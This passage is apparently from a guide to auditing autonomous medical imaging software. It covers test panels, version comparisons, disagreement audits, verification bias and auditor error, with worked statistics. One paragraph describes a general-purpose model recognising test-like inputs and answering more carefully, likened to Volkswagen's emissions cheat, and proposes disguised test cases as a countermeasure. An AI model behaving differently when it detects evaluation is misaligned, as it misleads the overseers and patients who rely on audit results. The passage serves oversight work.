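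Researchers have also compared the same people's scores on a panel and in the clinic. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) did this in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*. They gave each of 83 American radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of the radiologists read a fifth set two years later. The sets contained either 15 or 30 cancers and differed in how hard the cancers were to see. The researchers then ranked the radiologists by test score and by clinical record. The correlation would be 1 if the two rankings were identical and 0 if they were unrelated.

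The correlation was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity in the sets with 15 cancers that were harder to see, and close to zero in the sets with 30 cancers. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a panel reflects clinical work better when cancers are few and difficult, as they are in screening. However, the estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.46.

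Smaller studies disagree about whether sensitivity or specificity carries over from test sets to clinical practice. Miglioretti and colleagues cite a study of 27 American radiologists that found a correlation of 0.41 for specificity and no evidence of one for sensitivity. Soh and Lee, in *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well*, report a correlation of 0.57 between test scores and clinical sensitivity, and warn about generalising from specificity.

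The correlations are weak partly because clinical sensitivity is itself measured imprecisely. In the larger American comparison, each radiologist's figure was based on an average of 26 cancers. With that number, chance alone would typically shift the measured sensitivity of a radiologist whose true sensitivity is 87 per cent by six or seven percentage points, enough to put radiologists in the wrong order even if the panel were perfect. The true relationship is therefore probably stronger than the correlations suggest, but nobody can tell by how much.

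The level of scores on a panel does not reliably match the level in the clinic either. The American radiologists averaged a sensitivity of 69 per cent on the panels, where the standard was whether an expert group would have recalled the patient, and 87 per cent in the clinic, where it was whether the patient turned out to have cancer. *Test set readings predict clinical performance to a limited extent* (2013) found the opposite, with sensitivity 38 per cent higher on the test than in the clinic. Miglioretti and colleagues also looked up how the panel mammograms had been read when they first came through the clinic, mostly by other radiologists. When both sets of readings were judged by cancer diagnosis, sensitivity was 72 to 83 per cent on the panels and 73 to 83 per cent in the clinic. This suggests that the gap among the American radiologists came more from the choice of cases and the reference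 standard than from behaviour under test.

How a panel ranks readers matters less to a software auditor than whether a program that scores 95 per cent on the panel will also score 95 per cent in the service. The mammography studies give no reason to assume that it will. A panel can expose a very poor program, but a good score still needs to be supported by results from the service's own cases.

### Running a fixed panel on software

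People's performance varies from one test to the next. In a British cervical smear scheme, seven cytologists who had passed six rounds missed an abnormal smear in the seventh round, according to *Evaluation of proficiency testing as a method of assessing competence*. An organiser cannot tell from one such error whether it was a lapse or a sign of declining skill.

A locked model, one whose internal values stay fixed during use, normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. If the auditor runs 200 stored images in March and again in June and one answer differs, something in the system has changed, perhaps the version, the threshold that separates positive from negative, or a step that resizes the image before analysis. The auditor needs no statistics to show this, because the cases are identical and sampling noise can't explain the difference.

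An unchanged system can sometimes give different results on the same panel. Different processors can round numbers differently, which may change the answer for a case very close to the threshold. Some general-purpose models choose their output partly at random. The auditor should therefore run the panel several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal. It also helps to store the software's numerical score for each case. With a threshold of 0.50, a case whose score falls from 0.91 to 0.62 is still positive, but the drop shows that the system has changed.

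A panel tests only the parts of the system that its cases pass through. An auditor who feeds images straight into the model tests the model alone. If the images travel through the hospital's own archive and network, the panel also covers any compression or resizing on the way. The Central TB Division makes the same point about slides, noting that technicians who receive stained smears show only that they can read them, while those who receive unstained smears must also prepare and apply the stain.

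Stored images cannot test the cameras that clinics are using now. If half the clinics in the imaginary programme bought a new model of camera whose pictures the software reads badly, all 200 panel answers would stay the same while patients with disease were sent home undiagnosed. The answers would also stay the same if the clinics started to see a different group of patients, so an auditor has to look for both changes in the service's own data. Unchanged answers also don't prove that the software is unchanged, since a new version may agree with the old one on these 200 cases and differ on others.

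### Comparing two versions on the same cases

When a maker releases an update, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same panel. Suppose the panel contains 200 diseased cases. The old version misses 10 of them and the new one misses 18, including 4 that both miss.

| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 176 | 14 | 190 |
| Old version misses | 6 | 4 | 10 |
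| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The update fixed 6 errors and introduced 14, so sensitivity on this panel fell from 95 to 91 per cent. It is less certain that sensitivity would also fall among future patients, because another 200 cases might have contained more of the kind that the update fixes.

McNemar's test addresses that question using only the 20 cases on which the versions differ, not the 180 on which they agree. If the versions were equally sensitive, each of those 20 cases would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 20 tosses is 0.058. Doubling it, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.12. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant, so even eight additional misses are inconclusive.

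The p-value depends on how many of the old version's misses the new version corrects, as well as on the net change. If the new version had missed the same 10 cases as the old one and 8 more, the net change would still be 8, but all 8 disagreements would be new misses and the p-value would be about 0.008. An auditor who receives only the two totals cannot tell these situations apart, so the maker should hand over both versions' results for every case.

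An inconclusive test is also no evidence that the update is safe. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in sensitivity runs from zero to about 8 percentage points. In the imaginary programme, with 1,000 diseased patients a year, an 8-point fall would mean 80 more misses a year. The auditor can enlarge the panel. With 400 cases and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.02. It is also worth examining the 14 new misses before collecting more cases. If 10 of them show the same kind of lesion, the auditor has found a probable fault.

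### How a panel loses its value

A panel works only while its cases are new to the software. If the maker trains the software on them, it may reproduce the right answers for those images and still fail on similar ones. This leakage can happen without dishonesty, for example when the panel comes from a public collection or from a hospital that also sells images to developers. Removing the panel images from the training data is not enough, because a photograph of the same patient's eye from the previous year may be nearly identical.

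A maker can also tune a product to a panel without seeing any of its images. Suppose a maker has 20 candidate versions, each with a true sensitivity of 95 per cent, and they make errors independently of one another. If the auditor reports each version's score on 200 diseased cases, the best will probably score between 97 and 98 per cent by luck. The maker then releases that version and quotes its score, although the version is no better than the others.

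The usual remedy for both problems is to keep the panel secret, but secrecy limits feedback. Scottish graders could review every image and see where they had departed from the consensus, which helped them learn and let them challenge wrong answers. A software maker could use the same feedback to tune its software to the panel. An auditor can withhold it and report only a pass or a fail, but then the maker learns little about what to fix, and outsiders cannot check the answers. Secrecy is also hard to keep when the software runs on the maker's servers, since each test sends the maker the whole panel. An auditor can ask for a copy of the software to run on separate equipment, or forbid the maker by contract to keep the images.

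Even a panel that stays secret goes out of date, because clinics replace their cameras, treatment changes how disease looks, and a revised grading scheme may make a previously correct answer wrong. To keep the panel current and limit leakage, the organiser retires some cases each year and adds recent ones. A lower score may then mean only that the new cases are harder. The auditor can check this by running the old version of the software on the new cases too, if the maker still supplies it. Keeping a core of unchanged cases preserves the check for exact repetition, but exposes those cases for longer. If software does much better on the old core than on new cases of similar difficulty, the auditor has reason to suspect a leak.

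Software may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and switch their pollution controls fully on. A narrow image classifier can't detect a test unless someone builds in that ability, but a general-purpose model may do so without special code because it also processes the text around the image. Two hundred cases with numbered file names, no medical history and a request to "classify each image" differ from ordinary clinical work, and a model that has learnt to associate such material with tests may answer more carefully. Its score would then overstate its accuracy on patients, as laboratories' scores once did when they were told which urine samples were tests.

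Auditors can disguise test cases as real ones, and forensic laboratories have shown that this can be part of ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes invented cases into the work of six sections, from toxicology to fingerprints, alongside the declared tests it must take each year. In a screening service, the auditor would create a fictitious patient, give the image a plausible date and history, and send it through the normal queue. Someone has to keep the invented patient from taking up a real appointment and remove the patient from the records afterwards.

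Laboratories can sometimes recognise a disguised test. In the first ten that Peterson and Gaensslen sent to DNA laboratories, one laboratory recognised its case as a test. They estimated that a disguised test costs 7 to 50 times as much as a declared one, depending on how elaborate the disguise is. An auditor with a limited budget might therefore run the declared panel after every update and use a few disguised cases to check that the software gives the same answers in the ordinary queue. A general-purpose model's answers may vary between runs, so a single different answer would not show that the model had detected the test. The auditor would need to repeat the comparison many times, and every repetition makes the disguise harder to keep.

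## Investigating disagreements

In a disagreement audit, the auditor compares the software's results with another source of evidence about the same patients, and an expert investigates the cases where the two conflict. The expert therefore spends time on cases where one of the two is probably wrong, whereas most results in a random sample are correct.

The reasons for disagreements can be more useful than their number. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared software that looks for colonies of a drug-resistant bacterium on culture plates with technologists' readings of the same plates. A supervisor or laboratory director then reviewed the images on which they disagreed. Some disagreements arose because specimen residue had coloured the background, some because the colonies had a borderline colour, and some because the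 technologist had missed a colony that the software correctly detected. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

### Sources to compare with the software

| Source | Does it exist for cleared cases? | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's report | No | Hours or days | The clinician may have seen the software's result |
| Second algorithm | Yes | Minutes | It may miss the same disease |
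| Later outcome, such as a biopsy, a registry entry or a repeat visit | For some patients | Months or years | Many patients never get a biopsy or come back |

While clinicians still read every case, their reports are the easiest source to check the software against. Once they stop reading the cases the software calls negative, their reports can reveal its false alarms but not its misses. A hospital that starts by having a clinician read each case as well, as NHS England suggests for skin cancer software, loses this comparison when it moves to autonomous use. It can pay clinicians to keep reading a sample of cases, which is blinded re-reading if they cannot see the software's result.

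A second algorithm can check every cleared case on the day of the examination. Later outcomes can reveal disease that no reader could have seen in the image, but only for patients who have a further test.

### The pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) includes an example audit based on clinicians' reports. The software in the example checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The example is a protocol for hospitals to adapt and contains no results.

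In the simple version, the auditor collects all the X-rays that the software marked positive over a set period and checks each result against the image and the radiologist's report. This gives the share of positive results that were correct. It cannot reveal missed cases, because the audit includes no negative results.

The fuller version uses language-processing software to find reports that mention a pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax". The auditor compares these reports with the diagnostic software's results, and an expert radiologist settles any disagreements. The hospital does this first in shadow mode, when clinicians cannot see the software's results, and again after the software goes live. In shadow mode, the hospital can also calculate an "enhanced detection rate", which is the number of pneumothoraces that the software found but the report missed, divided by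 the total number of confirmed cases.

If the report and the software agree, the protocol counts both as correct. It therefore counts a pneumothorax that both missed as a true negative and leaves it out of the confirmed cases in the enhanced detection rate. After the software goes live, radiologists who can see its answer may adopt it, as the Vietnamese technicians adopted the results in their logs. The disagreement rate could then fall without the software or the radiologists becoming more accurate.

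The Royal College of Radiologists would also use the disagreement rate as a warning sign. In its example, a rise from 3 to 8 per cent over two audits leads to a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The rate alone does not show whether the software, the radiologists or the patients changed. The college accepts incomplete adjudication for tracking the rate, provided that auditors use the same method each time, but it recommends manual review for calculating sensitivity and specificity. It prefers a pathology result or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard, with the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as a fallback.

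### Five models that vote on each scan

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Stanford University that uses a second algorithm, called an ensembled monitoring model, to check software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Makers of commercial products rarely disclose how their software works, so the monitoring model needs only the scan and the software's final answer.

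The researchers trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 scans from a public collection. Each network examines a new scan and decides whether it shows a bleed. The monitoring model then counts how many of the five agree with the product, and this count sets the level of confidence:

| Product's result | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
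| Positive | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| Negative | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The rule for negative results is lenient. Even if four of the five networks find a bleed where the product found none, the product's result is treated as no less reliable than usual. The researchers chose the thresholds based on radiologists' advice and the product's accuracy at each level of agreement.

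They tested the monitoring model on 2,919 CT studies from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. For the commercial product, which the FDA had cleared, the counts were:

| Product's result and the networks' votes | Product correct | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all 5 agree | 632 | 21 |
| Positive, at least 1 disagrees | 151 | 39 |
| Negative, all 5 agree | 847 | 117 |
| Negative, at least 1 disagrees | 697 | 415 |

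By these counts the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60 per cent. A negative result was wrong 37 per cent of the time when at least one of the five networks disagreed with it, compared with 12 per cent when all five agreed. Reviewing the 1,112 disputed negatives would have uncovered 415 of the missed bleeds.

The other 117 would have gone undetected. Fang and colleagues stress that the product and all five networks were wrong together in only about 4 per cent of cases, but that figure includes the many scans that were easy to read. Among the missed bleeds, which matter most in a service that clears patients, the share was 22 per cent. Most of the shared errors involved very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, and the researchers warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

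The networks may also be less independent of the product than they seem, because the researchers could not find out whether its maker had trained it on the same public collection. They had more control over an open-source program that they also tested, so they trained it on one half of the collection and the networks on the other. In a later policy brief, Fang and colleagues add that the monitoring model's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were under-represented in the training data or differed from the test patients.

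Bleeds made up 45 per cent of the test set, far more than in most services, so the researchers recalculated the benefits at lower prevalences. They assumed that a radiologist would review every decreased-confidence result and always be right. For negative results at a prevalence of 30 per cent, this review raised accuracy by 3.4 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent. At 5 per cent prevalence, the gain was 0.41 per cent and the false-alarm rate was 1.4 per cent, which they considered a poor trade-off.

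That judgement suits a radiologist who reads every scan anyway, but an autonomous service might reasonably decide otherwise. If both percentages are shares of the negative results, 10,000 negatives would produce about 140 unnecessary reviews and 40 corrected misses. Finding a missed bleed in roughly every fifth review is a very good yield when nobody else would look at the scan. The larger problem is that the rule would leave about 160 of the roughly 200 misses uncorrected. A less lenient threshold would catch more of them but require more reviews.

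### Misses that both sources share

How many misses an audit reveals depends on how much the software's errors overlap with the comparator's. In the imaginary programme, the software misses 50 of the 1,000 patients with the disease. Suppose the comparator misses 100 of them, and the auditor investigates every disagreement correctly but accepts every agreement as right.

| Diseased patients whom both miss | Software misses that the audit reveals | Software's apparent sensitivity |
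|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent errors) | 45 | 950 of 995, or 95.5% |
| 30 | 20 | 950 of 970, or 97.9% |
| 50 (every software miss) | 0 | 950 of 950, or 100% |

The software's true sensitivity is 95 per cent in every row. If the software's and the comparator's errors are independent, the comparator misses a tenth of the 50 diseased patients whom the software missed, the same share as among all diseased patients, and the audit's estimate is nearly right. But their errors usually overlap, because a faint lesion is hard for any reader to see, and the more they overlap, the better the software appears.

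A comparator's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. A comparator that misses 300 of the 1,000 patients would still reveal 35 of the software's 50 misses if its errors were independent of the software's. The more accurate comparator in the middle row reveals only 20. An auditor should prefer a comparator with different training data or, better, a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test instead of another reading of the same photograph.

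The Stanford counts show the same effect in real scans. An auditor who investigated only the scans on which at least one network disagreed, and accepted the rest as correct, would have concluded that the product found 804 of 1,219 bleeds (66 per cent). It in fact found 783 of 1,315 (60 per cent).

Some statistical methods estimate how many patients both sources missed using only the pattern of agreement between them, often by assuming that their errors are independent. In the middle row, the comparator alone finds 20 patients, the software alone finds 70 and both find 880. Assuming independence gives an estimate of about 1.6 patients missed by both (20 × 70 ÷ 880), but the true number is 30. More elaborate models allow the errors to be correlated, but according to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), different models can fit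 the same data equally well and produce very different estimates of accuracy.

### Checking a sample of the agreements

Laboratories once commonly evaluated new tests by discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. They ran the new test and an older one on every specimen, used a third test to settle disagreements, and corrected the older test's results accordingly. They then calculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity against the corrected results.

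Statisticians objected that this procedure can change the older test's result only where it conflicts with the new test. Each correction favours the new test, while errors that both tests made remain in the table as correct answers. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, note that the resolved figures are always higher than the original ones. They add that the resolved figures can still be closer to the truth, because errors in the older test can make a good new test look worse than it is. An auditor cannot tell from the disagreements alone which set of figures is more accurate.

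The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect third test. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* also reports that experts typically advise against it. Investigating disagreements is still worthwhile if the results stay out of the accuracy figures. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers ran further tests on the disputed specimens and reported the results, but left the original sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

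To repair the estimate, the auditor also has to verify a random sample of the agreements. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented set of 3,000 specimens, from which they take 200 in each combination of results and apply a perfect third test:

| New test | Older test | Specimens | Diseased among the 200 verified | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
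| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test found an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6 per cent. Assuming the older test was always right would have given 90 per cent, and resolving only the disagreements would have given 98.6 per cent. Verifying 800 specimens gave the precision that would otherwise have taken about 1,450 verifications, because the first two tests had already sorted the specimens into groups with very different rates of disease.

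About two-thirds of those specimens were diseased, so the example is weak evidence about precision in screening. In the imaginary programme, suppose a second algorithm disagrees with the first on 3,000 of the 60,000 cleared cases, including 20 of the 50 misses. The other 30 misses are among the 57,000 cases that both algorithms cleared. An auditor who verifies all 3,000 disputed cases and one in ten of the agreed ones, 8,700 in total, should find 20 misses in the first group and about three in the second. Multiplying the three by ten and adding the 20 gives the correct total of 50. But the sample of agreed cases could easily contain no misses or six, which would put the estimated total at 20 or 80 and the estimated sensitivity at 98 or 92 per cent.

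A simple random sample of 8,700 cleared cases would estimate the total number of missed patients about as precisely as the audit that used the second algorithm, but it would identify only about seven of them, compared with 23. When errors overlap this much, the second algorithm is mainly useful for finding more patients who need to be recalled.

Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, avoid verifying the agreements by using what they already know about the comparator. They work for Medtronic, a device maker, and were updating software that checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for an irregular rhythm. The new version and the comparator, the old version, disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts judged only those. To estimate the new version's correct detections, the researchers started with the number they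 expected from the old version, subtracted the correct detections only the old version made and added those only the new version made.

In the imaginary programme with 30 shared misses, the same calculation starts with the comparator's 900 detections, subtracts 20 and adds 70, giving the correct total of 950. But it works only if the auditor knows how many patients have the disease and how many of them the comparator detects. If the auditor wrongly believed that the comparator's sensitivity was 93 per cent instead of 90, the software's estimated sensitivity would be 98 per cent instead of 95.

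Musgrove and colleagues checked their estimates on 1,372 other expert-labelled recordings. The new version's specificity was 88.9 per cent, close to the estimated 87.5 per cent, but the old version's was 81.4 per cent, compared with the 72.7 per cent they had assumed. Accuracy measured before deployment can change in this way, so an audit that relies on an old figure may carry over the error it was meant to detect.

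### When only positive results lead to a biopsy

Discrepant analysis is one form of a more general problem called partial verification, in which only some patients receive the reference standard and the result under audit influences which ones. This is common when the reference standard is a biopsy, because doctors rarely biopsy a patient whose test was negative.

If the imaginary programme biopsied only the patients the software classed as positive, it would confirm disease in 950 people. The software would have detected all of them, so its raw sensitivity would be 100 per cent, however many patients with disease it had missed. Verifying a few of the cleared patients does not solve the problem if the auditor simply adds them to the table, as the Mexican smear figures showed.

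The Begg-Greenes correction, which takes its name from Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, scales up the verified patients in each group to the size of the whole group:

sensitivity = (N₊ × p₊) ÷ (N₊ × p₊ + N₋ × p₋)

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of patients with positive and negative results, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease. The earlier calculation that scaled five misses among 6,000 re-read cases up to 50 uses the same formula. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies the correction to breast needle samples, using the patients whose tissue a laboratory had examined to estimate how many unverified patients had cancer.

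The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who receive the reference standard are no more likely to have the disease than those who do not. This holds when patients are selected at random, but often fails in ordinary care. Suppose 1,200 cleared patients develop worrying symptoms, doctors biopsy all of them, and 20 prove to have the disease. The formula would apply their rate of one in 60 to all 60,000 cleared patients, producing 1,000 misses and a sensitivity of 49 per cent. Without any correction, sensitivity would be 950 out of 970, or 98 per cent, compared with the true figure of 95 per cent.

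An auditor who knows which patients had symptoms can apply the correction separately to each group. The 1,200 patients with symptoms account for 20 misses. If the auditor also verifies a random tenth of the 58,800 patients without symptoms and finds three misses, that group accounts for another 30. This works only if the records include whatever influenced the decision to biopsy, and some influences, such as a doctor's unease about a mole, may never be recorded.

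Every version of the correction requires verifying at least some cleared cases. Otherwise, the share p₋ would be zero divided by zero, and the data would be compatible with any number of misses from none to 60,000. The programme could still calculate how often positive results were right, but it would need some evidence about cleared patients to calculate sensitivity or the miss rate.

### Registries and repeat visits

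Later outcomes can supply some of that evidence without an extra examination. A cancer registry records diagnoses across a region or country, so an auditor can search it for cleared patients who later turned out to have had cancer. For diseases without a registry, the auditor can use hospital records or the next screening visit.

The auditor first has to choose how long after the examination to keep counting diagnoses. A short period leaves out slow-growing disease, while a long one includes disease that began after the examination. Suppose 40 of the 50 patients whom the software missed are diagnosed within two years, and another 100 cleared patients develop the disease and are diagnosed in that time. The registry would list 140 diagnoses, only 40 of which the software had missed. An expert can review the original images to separate the two groups, but as in radiology peer review, knowing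 the later diagnosis can bias the expert's judgment. If the original images show no disease even in hindsight, the auditor may be unable to tell whether it was already there.

Patients who drop out of the records cause a different error. Some move away, die of another cause or seek care from a provider that does not report to the registry. A misspelt name or wrong date of birth can also prevent a match. In each case, a missing diagnosis looks the same as good health. If the auditor can trace only 45,000 of the 60,000 cleared patients and finds 30 misses among them, the miss rate is one in 1,500. Dividing by all 60,000 would give one in 2,000. Even the first figure assumes that the untraced patients are as healthy as the others, which is doubtful if illness or false reassurance kept some of them from follow-up.

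The software's result can also affect who receives a diagnosis. A patient who gets a "no disease" letter may ignore a symptom, and a doctor who sees the letter may put off a biopsy. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examines a similar problem in cancer screening trials that use two tests in sequence and confirm disease status in few participants. The size of the bias depends on the prevalence, the proportion of participants who have a further procedure, and the chance that both tests miss the same case.

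If the same software reads every image first, it may miss a small lesion one year and clear the patient again the next, because the lesion may look much the same. The miss will then be found only once the disease has grown enough for the software to detect it, or when the patient sees a clinician for another reason. A programme can catch some of these misses sooner by having a clinician or a different algorithm read the images from a random share of repeat visits.

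Because of the delay, the evidence also often concerns software that is no longer in use. If patients visit yearly and auditors need another six months to receive and match their records, a fault introduced in January might not become visible until the middle of the following year. By then the maker may have released several updates. The auditor can run the current version on the stored images of the patients whom the old version missed. If it misses them too, the fault is probably still there, but if it detects them, the auditor still needs recent cases to check whether the update introduced new misses.

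## When the auditors also make mistakes

An audit compares the software's results with the auditors' judgement, which is also sometimes wrong. Suppose auditors re-read 12,000 of the cases that the software cleared in the imaginary programme. At a miss rate of one in 1,200, the sample contains 10 diseased cases that the software missed. The auditors detect 90 per cent of diseased cases and wrongly flag only 2 per cent of healthy ones, so they flag 9 of the 10 misses and about 240 of the 11,990 healthy cases, a total of 249. Counting every flag as a miss would put the miss rate at about one in 48, which is about 25 times the true rate.

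The same auditors would distort an audit of bad software much less. If 1,200 of the 12,000 cleared cases were misses, they would flag 1,080 of those and 216 healthy cases, and the total of 1,296 would be only 8 per cent too high. If the software missed nobody, they would flag 240 healthy cases. The number of false flags hardly changes, because most cleared cases are healthy either way. As software improves, real misses become rarer and the auditors' mistakes make up more of the flags.

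### Checkers' errors in Indian tuberculosis laboratories

Tuberculosis programmes can count their checkers' errors because a referee settles each disagreement. *Application of lot sampling of sputum AFB smears* (Selvakumar, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2005) compared two groups of checkers. District supervisors with no training in quality assurance re-read 1,547 slides, disagreed with the original technicians on 4.7 per cent (about 73 slides) and made 70 errors. Technicians at a reference laboratory, who had that training, re-read 726 slides, disagreed on 1 per cent and made 2 errors.

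The supervisors judged that the microscopy centres had misread nearly one slide in 20, but almost all of these errors were the supervisors' own. Comparing the supervisors with the technicians is harder, because the supervisors apparently checked slides from the main centres and the technicians checked slides from additional ones, so one group may have had harder slides. But a difference in slides is unlikely to explain why the supervisors were wrong in nearly every disagreement.

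Supervisors did better in Delhi, where they worked under supervision at a reference laboratory. They re-read 12,162 slides and disagreed with the original result on 204. They were wrong in 54 of those disagreements (26.5 per cent), according to *Random blinded rechecking of AFB smears in a pilot project* (Sidiq, Hanif and colleagues, 2016).

In *Lot Quality Assurance Sampling of Sputum Acid-Fast Bacillus Smears* (Selvakumar, Murthy and colleagues, 2005), checkers at a national reference laboratory re-read 96 slides from each of 12 centres and made 7 errors, compared with 9 by the centres' technicians. The researchers took this as a sign of good checking, but the checkers missed 6 positive slides and the technicians missed only 3. The numbers are small, and some slides were more than a year old, so the stain may have faded before the checkers saw them.

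### Arbiters, panels, biopsies and known cases

In the example, an arbiter could re-read the 249 flagged cases. If the arbiter is as accurate as the first auditor and errs independently, 8 of the 9 real misses and 5 of the 240 false flags will remain. A more expensive design has two auditors read every case and sends only their disagreements to the arbiter:

| Design | Total readings | Misses found | Healthy cases wrongly counted as misses |
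|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 12,000 | 9 | 240 |
| One auditor, then an arbiter for the flagged cases | 12,249 | 8 | 5 |
| Two auditors, then an arbiter for their disagreements | About 24,470 | Nearly 10 | 14 |

Adding a second auditor doubles the work and finds one or two more misses. The final count is also less accurate, because two auditors raise more false flags and sometimes both raise the same one.

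These figures assume that the arbiter errs independently, which is doubtful because a speck of dust on the camera lens can look like a bleed to both readers. If the arbiter wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the false flags instead of 2 per cent, 48 false flags would remain and the miss rate would look more than five times too high. The auditors' work therefore has to be checked too. Stop TB Partnership records the first controllers' errors alongside the laboratories', has the second controllers' verdicts reviewed from time to time, and limits each first controller to between five and ten conventionally stained slides a day.

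A consensus panel can use evidence beyond the image, such as the patient's history and later tests. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, explain that most conditions have no single, error-free test. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians reviewed each patient's record, and at least two had to agree on the diagnosis. They did not see one another's answers, so a forceful colleague could not sway the others. They also did not see the result of the test under study. A panel that sees that result tends to overstate the test's accuracy, which *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* calls incorporation bias.

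Three experts would need 36,000 readings to judge the whole sample but only 747 to judge the flagged cases. Judging only the flagged cases leaves out any miss that the first auditor overlooked.

Panels also have to decide what to do with cases on which they cannot agree. Organisers of panel tests usually discard them, which leaves an easier sample. Suppose a panel reviews all 12,000 cases and cannot agree on 4 of the 10 misses, because the disease is faint, or on 100 of the healthy cases. Without those 104 cases, the audit finds 6 misses in 11,896, or about one in 1,980, when the true rate is one in 1,200. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues warn in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018* that forcing the experts to answer yes or no can also bias the result. It is more honest to calculate the rate twice, counting the undecided cases first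 as healthy and then as diseased. The resulting range, from one in 2,000 to one in 109, is too wide to be of much use, but it reflects what the panel knows.

A biopsy can settle many of these cases, but it is invasive, and doctors take tissue only when they strongly suspect cancer, as *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out. In the example, doctors could hardly justify a biopsy for anyone except the 249 flagged patients. Testing all of them would put 240 healthy people through the procedure to confirm nine misses, and the tenth miss would remain unknown. A biopsy can also be wrong, because the needle can miss the tumour.

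Less invasive tests often leave the same gap. A South African tuberculosis survey screened 35,191 people and asked for sputum from the 9,066 with symptoms or an abnormal chest X-ray. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* later used this survey to evaluate X-ray software. It had to exclude people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray, some of whom may have had tuberculosis. Autonomous software would clear many people like these. Researchers can close the gap when the confirmatory test is harmless. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of heart disease in children, gave a full ultrasound examination to every child who screened positive and to a random sample of those who screened negative.

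Seeding measures how often the auditors make mistakes but doesn't correct them. The organiser mixes cases with known answers into the sample and counts how many the auditors get wrong. In *Proficiency to Read Sputum AFB Smears by Senior Tuberculosis Laboratory Supervisors*, Selvakumar, Kumar and colleagues describe a similar test, in which 342 trainee supervisors each read the same 15 to 20 slides blind at the start and end of a two-week course. Adding 200 diseased and 500 healthy cases to the example would increase the auditors' reading by about 6 per cent. As in a panel test, the known cases may be easier than the real ones.

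### Correcting for the auditors' error rates

If the organiser knows the auditors' sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the overall rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false flags that the auditors would raise if everyone were healthy, and the denominator allows for the misses they overlook. In the example, the auditors flag 249 of 12,000 cases, or 2.075 per cent. Subtracting 2 per cent leaves 0.075 per cent, and dividing by 0.88 gives 0.085 per cent, which is about 10 misses. The formula gives the right total but doesn't show which of the 249 patients to recall.

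It also works this well only because the example supplies the auditors' exact error rates. With the same 249 flags, a small error in the assumed false-flag rate changes the answer completely:

| Assumed share of healthy cases that auditors flag | Estimated misses among 12,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 78 |
| 1.9% | 24 |
| 2.0% | 10 |
| 2.1% | −3 |
| 2.5% | −58 |

The number of misses cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means the assumed error rates do not fit the data, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The auditors' sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 80 per cent instead of 90, the estimate would rise only from about 10 to between 11 and 12.

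Even if the organiser knew both error rates exactly, chance would give the estimate a standard error (the typical distance from the true value) of about 18 misses. If the organiser had measured the false-flag rate on 500 healthy seeded cases, the standard error would be about 87 misses on an estimate of 10. Reducing it to about 25 would take roughly 12,000 healthy seeded cases, as many as in the audit itself. These figures are rough because the confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

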